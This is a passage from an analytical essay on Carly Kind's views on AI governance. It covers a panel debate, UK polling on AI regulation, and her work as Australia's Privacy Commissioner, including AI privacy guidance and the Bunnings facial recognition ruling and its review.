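When Thornhill remarked that there were dozens of ethical codes for AI and asked whose ethics should count, Kind said she hoped the days of such codes were over, because "I don't think that they served us well". She dated the debate on AI ethics to about 2016, the year of the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election and the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion Go player. People then spent years looking for one fixed code that everybody could accept, but what is right depends on how AI is used and on local culture and politics. She preferred the newer work on procedure, such as how to release a product responsibly.

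This is harsher than her view in 2020, when she called ethics a placeholder for regulation. It may also be a little unfair to the codes. Brill pointed out that an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and Microsoft had built its own standard on ethical principles. Procedures such as impact assessments also need a standard, because a company cannot judge whether an impact is acceptable until somebody has said what counts as harm.

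Kind answered that the hardest of these judgements should be made through politics. She gave the example of a school system that is short of money. AI might help to fill the gap and bring education to children who would otherwise get less of it, or people might think that using it this way goes too far. Testing the software cannot settle that question, and she did not think technology companies should settle it. Elected politicians at least have to defend such a choice to the people it affects.

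She did not explain how the choice would reach them. A head teacher can buy a chatbot subscription today, and thousands of schools may depend on chatbots by the time Parliament debates the matter. If the decision is to be political, someone needs the power to hold back a product until it is made, which relates to her question about release. In her answer on medicine, she also said that regulators have to be involved, but she did not say which choices an unelected regulator may make and which need a vote.

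### AI as a natural resource

Thornhill ended by asking each speaker for one thing that would increase the benefits of AI and reduce the risks. Brill chose conversation with outsiders and Almond chose careful design. Kind, who said she was trying to be provocative, suggested thinking of AI as a newly unearthed natural resource and asking how to govern it in the public interest and across borders. This might lead to new ideas about public participation, taxation and sharing the benefits.

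She had said earlier that the technology ought to serve the public good because the data all of us generate had helped to build it. Real World Data Science reported that Jack Stilgoe of University College London had made a related complaint in December 2022, that private firms profit from systems trained on public data.

The oil side of the analogy is fairly clear. In many countries the state owns underground oil, licenses companies to extract it, taxes them and spends the money on the public. Kind did not say what would correspond to the oil.

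Training data is the obvious candidate for a national resource, but much of it already has owners. A novelist holds the copyright in her novel, and a government that declared the novel a national resource would be taking it from her. Someone in the audience had just asked how the people who make such content would get paid, and Brill replied only that Bing cites its sources and that Microsoft was thinking about compensation. People also have rights over their personal data, including a right to have it deleted. Copying a text does not use it up, so a royalty on each copy, modelled on the royalty on a barrel of oil, would be hard to justify as payment for something lost.

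The analogy works better for large public datasets. The Open Data Institute told a Commons committee in January 2022 that major national data assets held by the government should count as a kind of public good (ODI, 2022). It called data a form of infrastructure, which is probably a more exact comparison than Kind's. A government could, for example, license access to health records in return for a share of the revenue or free use of the resulting product in hospitals, though it would still have to protect patients' privacy.

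Models are a harder case because, as Kind acknowledged, companies have spent a great deal of their own money on them. A government can tax the profits from a model without calling the model a resource, provided the profits arise in its own country. Tax also leaves control with the companies. In *Who learns and who profits in the era of AI?*, Rikap objects to a few companies controlling both the development of AI and the gains from it, and redistribution would deal only with the gains.

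The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Kind's other views. Oil exists before anyone decides to use it, whereas people design AI, and she had begun the evening by insisting that AI's effects were not inevitable. Two months earlier, in her review of the year, she had written about moving beyond "tired data metaphors" and extractive uses of data. She did not mention that an oil company needs a licence before it drills, which may be the most useful part of the analogy.

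### What she said the public wants

When asked about the benefits of AI, Kind described what people had told the Institute. They wanted AI to improve services that matter to them, above all health, and were less interested in its use in education. They also wanted someone independent to verify that the systems were accurate and worked equally well for everyone. Kind thought news stories about facial recognition errors had shaped both demands. She said many hesitant people felt they had no power over where technology was going, and she rejected the idea that they were against technology itself.

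The Institute's later surveys support part of this. Parker reports that in 2024, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, ten percentage points more than in 2022–23. In late 2025 the Institute polled a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults about regulation alone.

| What the late-2025 poll asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Should AI products wait until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down? | 89% agreed |
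| Should there be limits or bans on some uses for ethical or social reasons, despite their economic benefits? | Almost three-quarters agreed |
| Is it important to keep up with other countries, even if this means lighter rules? | 38% agreed |
| Is it important that AI is regulated independently? | 89% said it was; 1% said "not at all" |
| Should safety testing be mandatory? | 82% were in favour |

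Some of these figures probably overstate how strongly people feel, because it is easy to agree that products should be safe and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. But that tendency should also have raised support for keeping up with other countries, which only 38% agreed with. Doteveryone's forced-choice question in 2020 avoided the problem, and a smaller majority, 64%, favoured heavier regulation.

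The poll is good evidence for Kind's claim about independent oversight. It also supports her point about powerlessness, since the people who expected AI to affect them worst, including older people and those without a degree, felt least able to influence how the country governs it. It does not measure whether people want AI in health more than in schools. For that claim, Kind relied on the Institute's earlier research, which she did not describe in detail.

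### Questions she left to others

Alan Raul, the lawyer from Sidley Austin, asked the panel to describe the ideal regulator and the law it should work under. Thornhill added an online question about whether regulators were equipped to understand these tools, and put both questions to Almond. Almond said the answer depended on the field, but that he would want a curious regulator whose skills kept pace with Microsoft's. Kind did not answer either question. Thornhill then took three more, on payment for creators, independent audit and the reach of EU law, and when he turned to Kind, she said she had nothing novel to add.

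Time was short, but she had given MPs a detailed list in 2020 of what a regulator needs, and it would have been useful here. She also did not challenge Almond's suggestion that a market in private audits could spare regulators from having to be everywhere. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and cannot compel the company to hand anything over unless a law gives it that power.

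She also did not talk about extreme risks, such as people losing control of AI. The closest the debate came was a question about when AI would become conscious. Thornhill offered it to Kind, who passed it to Brill. On 19 April 2023 Kind gave opening remarks at a parliamentary round table on the government's AI white paper, a few weeks after more than a thousand technologists had called for a pause in AI experiments. Policy Connect's *AI and Ethics* (2023) summarises the meeting, but it was held under the Chatham House rule, which forbids reporting who said what. Her maternity leave began the next month. She was still away in November, when the government held its AI Safety Summit and extreme risks dominated debate about AI, so her silence on them is weak evidence of what she thought.

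## Her statements as Australia's Privacy Commissioner from 2024

When Kind took office in February 2024, she gained powers that she had spent years urging governments to give to regulators. But unlike a research institute, which can simply call a practice harmful, a commissioner who acts against a company has to show which rule it broke and may have to defend her reasons if the company challenges them.

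### What the Commissioner can do

The Privacy Act 1988 requires Australian government agencies, organisations with a turnover above A$3 million a year and some smaller ones to follow the thirteen Australian Privacy Principles on collecting, using and protecting personal information. The Commissioner can investigate with or without a complaint. If she finds a breach, she can issue a determination, a formal decision that can order the organisation to stop and remedy the breach. She has to ask the Federal Court to impose a substantial fine. An organisation that disagrees with a determination can take it to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considers the case anew and can replace her decision with its own.

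Parliament extended these powers in late 2024. The OAIC's *Inquiry into the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 provisions*, its submission to the senators examining the bill, explains that the Commissioner could seek penalties only for serious or repeated breaches, which left her few ways to act on lesser ones. The bill added a middle tier of penalties and infringement notices, similar to on-the-spot fines, for administrative failures such as having no privacy policy. It also let her order a company to prevent foreseeable harm, for instance by paying for identity-theft support after a data breach. The OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under the new powers on 3 December 2026.

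Her office can therefore inspect, demand reasons and impose consequences, as accountability requires. But companies do not need her approval to launch a product, so she cannot decide when one is ready for the public. In 2023, she had wanted regulators to share in that decision.

### The first speeches, May 2024

Around Privacy Awareness Week, Kind gave keynotes to technology companies on 2 May, to privacy professionals in Sydney on 6 May and at the Queensland regulator's launch event in Brisbane on 7 May. In all three, she pressed the government to reform the Privacy Act.

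In *Queensland Privacy Awareness Week 2024 launch* (2024), Kind spoke about power. She described how governments had used personal information against journalists and activists after 2001, and how companies had since acquired similar power over their customers. She thought AI could either spread power or concentrate it. Generative tools were disrupting some industries where power had been centralised, but a few technology companies controlled much of the data, computing power and expertise behind them.

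The Sydney speech, *IAPP Sydney KnowledgeNet May 2024* (2024), had the most practical advice on AI. Kind told privacy staff that they could not go wrong with a precautionary approach. She said they should assess the risks before using personal information in a language model, and be open about where they used AI. She sympathised with people whose job is to tell colleagues to slow down while their employer judges them on speed and revenue, a problem she had written about in 2020. She advised them to convince those colleagues that privacy is good for business. She had once had to do similar persuasion at the UN Refugee Agency in West Africa, where staff took data protection seriously only after she explained how sharing refugees' biometric records could expose people to the governments they had fled.

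The example doesn't apply easily to companies. The agency's staff already wanted to protect refugees, and better privacy helped them do that, but a company that makes its money by profiling people may lose income if it stops. Kind had made that argument when she told MPs why self-regulation had failed.

On 2 May, in *Privacy by Design Awards 2024* (2024), Kind said that more than 90% of users had chosen to block tracking when Apple gave them the option across iPhone apps. She had lacked this kind of evidence about people's behaviour when Damian Hinds questioned her in 2020. The figure shows that people will protect their data when it takes one tap, but not how much effort or money they would spend on it.

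That week she also told a reporter, Ilanbey (2024), that she was not terrified of a future with AI but was concerned about the speed of its rollout, and frustrated that big technology companies were pushing for it without adequate safeguards. She had said something similar about chatbots at Chatham House. Her advice in the speeches, however, was mostly for the organisations that buy and use such tools. Her office could reach those organisations more easily than the big technology companies.

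### The AI guidance of October 2024

On 21 October 2024 the OAIC published two guides to how the existing Act applies to AI. Kind said in the OAIC's *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business* that the guides "should remove any doubt" about how the Act applies, and that nobody should use an AI product simply because it is available.

One guide is for organisations that use commercial AI products. Gordon and Burrett (2024) report in *OAIC clarifies artificial intelligence (AI) privacy obligations* that the OAIC considers it best practice to keep personal information out of publicly available chatbots, and wants organisations to carry out a privacy impact assessment before introducing a new system.

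The OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* is for developers and is more demanding. Developers cannot assume they may train a model on personal information just because it is on the public web. Scraping may be an unfair way to collect it, since the people concerned usually don't know. Many photographs reveal sensitive information such as race or health, so developers generally need consent to collect them and generally have to delete any they collect by accident. Even a false statement a chatbot generates about a real person counts as personal information.

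If a bank wanted to train a chatbot on ten years of customer emails, that would be a new purpose, because the customers wrote to sort out problems with their accounts. Without their consent, the bank would have to establish that they would reasonably have expected this use and that it is related to the original purpose. Somebody who complained about a mortgage fee in 2017 probably did not expect that. The OAIC thinks this will be difficult to establish in many cases, and advises developers in doubt to seek consent or offer a real chance to opt out.

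Stephanie Otorepec, a director at the OAIC, points out in *Can personal information be used to develop or train a generative AI* that the Australian Act has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" provision that European companies can use to justify some processing without consent. She adds that developers do not yet have a reliable way to remove information from a trained model, so mistakes are hard to fix.

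The guidance deals with only part of what had worried Kind about chatbots. The developers' guide covers what goes into a model but expressly leaves out testing and release, so a company could train a chatbot on lawfully collected data and still release it half-finished. In *Australian Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind breaks down new rules*, an interview for the consultancy Protiviti, Kind said she would like Australia to consider regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox would let the regulator see a product before launch, but normally only if the company volunteered.

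### The Bunnings case

Kind ruled in October 2024 that Bunnings, a chain of large hardware shops, had broken the Privacy Act by using facial recognition in 63 of its shops between November 2018 and November 2021. The system captured the face of everyone who came in, probably hundreds of thousands of people, and compared each face with those of people the company linked to violence, abuse or crime. Kind published her decision on 19 November 2024, as the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool* records.

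The Act treats biometric information as sensitive, so an organisation generally needs consent to collect it. Bunnings had no consent and relied on exceptions for tackling unlawful activity and serious threats to safety. To decide whether the exceptions applied, Kind considered whether the system was effective, whether Bunnings could have used something less intrusive, and whether the benefits outweighed the loss of privacy.

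Kind explained her decision on Bunnings in *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*. The system was designed to spot repeat offenders, who in her view accounted for only a small portion of the threats to the shops. A mask or balaclava could defeat it, and a false match could get an innocent customer thrown out. She weighed these limited benefits against the covert scanning of everyone who walked in. She also found that Bunnings had not properly told its customers about the system and lacked adequate internal procedures. She did not fine the company. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling on investigation into Bunnings Group Ltd use of facial recognition technology*, she ordered it not to repeat the practice, to publish a statement and, after a year, to destroy the data it still held.

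Bunnings (2024) announced the same day that it would seek a review. Its managing director, Mike Schneider, said that the same group of people caused about 70% of incidents, and that staff could not enforce bans by eye among thousands of daily visitors. He said that incidents had clearly fallen in the trial shops compared with other shops, and that theft had fallen significantly. The system took 0.00417 seconds to delete the face of anyone who was not on the list, and staff checked any match. He also argued that protecting even one person from injury would justify the technology.

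That last argument would justify cameras in almost any public building. The 70% figure is a more serious challenge, because it conflicts with Kind's view that repeat offenders were a small part of the problem. It is not conclusive, because the system can recognise only people already on the list when they come back. Schneider's statement also included no figures for the fall in incidents or theft, so readers cannot tell how much the cameras helped.

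The Tribunal ruled in February 2026, after hearing evidence from people who worked for Bunnings. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Crime 'entitled' Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data*, a Melbourne manager estimated that his team faced threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days. The company calculated that a tenth of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses. The Tribunal also considered the shops' size and layout, and that they sell axes and drills, which a violent customer can use as weapons.

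The Tribunal concluded that Bunnings could scan faces without consent, but only to fight crime and protect people in its shops. This reversed Kind's most important finding. The OAIC emphasised the findings that the Tribunal upheld. The Tribunal agreed that Bunnings had failed to give proper notice and should have carried out a documented risk assessment, and that holding an image of a face even for a moment counts as collecting it. It also accepted the factors Kind had used to decide whether an exception applied. *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, in the Law Society of New South Wales's journal, LSJ, likewise concludes that the Tribunal kept her framework but disagreed with her on the facts. Bunnings welcomed the ruling and accepted the criticism of its signs and privacy policy.

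### What she said about facial recognition afterwards

Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". That reading is partly fair, since a bookshop, for example, cannot claim that its stock is dangerous. But the ruling sets a lower standard than she had. In 2024 she had written that retailers who found facial recognition necessary and proportionate would still have to make sure customers could give informed consent, whereas a retailer that qualifies for an exception does not need consent. Commentators in Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* feared that many more retailers would now try to qualify.

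Between her Bunnings decision and the Tribunal's ruling, Kind also found against Kmart, which had used facial recognition in 28 stores to detect refund fraud. This second case led her to deny that she was banning the technology. In *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*, published in September 2025, she wrote that she would keep judging each use in its context unless Parliament specifically authorised such systems. She would ask whether the place was one people have to visit, such as a supermarket or pharmacy, and whether the company had chosen the technology merely because it was cheaper than staff.

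She has since strengthened her call for caution. In May 2024 she advised privacy staff to take a precautionary approach. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, issued after the Tribunal's ruling, she said that Australian law requires such an approach for facial recognition. The Tribunal's insistence on a documented risk assessment partly supports her. She also cited an OAIC survey in which the share of Australians who call facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. These figures are good evidence of growing worry, but they do not show how many people would accept the cameras if they were told about them and the aim was to stop assaults on staff. The Tribunal is due to hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027.

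### The reform she asked for

Kind has asked most persistently for a duty on organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. The OAIC told senators in 2024 that, under the present law, an organisation mostly has to show that the data are reasonably necessary for its activities, which it chooses itself. It can also rely on consent, which people often give because they see no alternative. Kind told the technology companies on 2 May that they would not be able to "consent out" of the new duty. For example, a weather app that sold its users' location histories could no longer defend itself by showing that they had ticked a consent box. In October she said the duty would help ensure that uses of AI "pass the pub test", meaning that ordinary people would find them acceptable.

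The submission gives an example of what her office could not do without it. TikTok offers tracking pixels, pieces of code on other companies' websites that record what visitors do there. The OAIC considered many tools of this kind harmful and invasive, but its preliminary inquiries found no clear breach of the law, so it did not open an investigation.

The submission is the agency's text, not Kind's personal evidence. According to the Parliament of Australia, the committee also held a hearing in Canberra on 22 October 2024, and the Hansard transcript would record anything she told senators in person.

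Parliament left the duty out of the 2024 reforms. The government included it in a draft bill on 31 August 2026, announced in the Attorney-General’s Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). The government took comments until 18 September, and the department's *Privacy Reform* describes the bill as subject to further consideration.

The obvious objection is that "fair and reasonable" is vague, and Kind's own 2020 remarks on fairness and specific standards support it. The proposal lists factors to consider, such as what consumers would expect and the risk of unjustified harm, but Kind and the Tribunal applied the same factors to the same cameras at Bunnings and reached opposite conclusions. A broad duty would probably produce more such disagreements, at least until there were enough rulings to guide companies. It would still let Kind act on practices such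 as TikTok's, where she now has no clear rule to enforce.

### Choosing cases

The OAIC (2026) reported in October 2026 that demand on Kind's office is growing, so she has to be selective. In Brisbane she listed her priorities: opaque terms of service, tracking, algorithmic profiling with harmful results, generative AI and biometrics. Her office was also starting to ask what connected cars record about their drivers and whether manufacturers share it with insurers. By June 2025 the office was seeking penalties from Medibank, a health insurer, over a major data breach. Shao, who heard Kind speak that month, described the office's approach as more proactive.

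A few large cases can warn a whole industry, but they take a long time. Kind told the Brisbane audience that her office had taken only 11 months to bring Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to the Federal Court. The data breach had happened in February 2022, and the court did not impose the A$5.8 million penalty until October 2025. Bunnings learned whether its cameras were lawful more than four years after its trial of them ended. The new infringement notices are much quicker, but they apply only to minor faults.

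She also suggested in May 2024 that regulators could use AI to handle complaints faster, and that they might need new methods such as algorithmic audits. The APS AI Tracker, which follows what Australian agencies disclose, reports in *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* that her own office (the OAIC) stated until October 2026 that it used no AI. The OAIC now uses AI to summarise documents and sort data and is testing tools that look for regulatory risks, but it rules out using AI to make statutory decisions.
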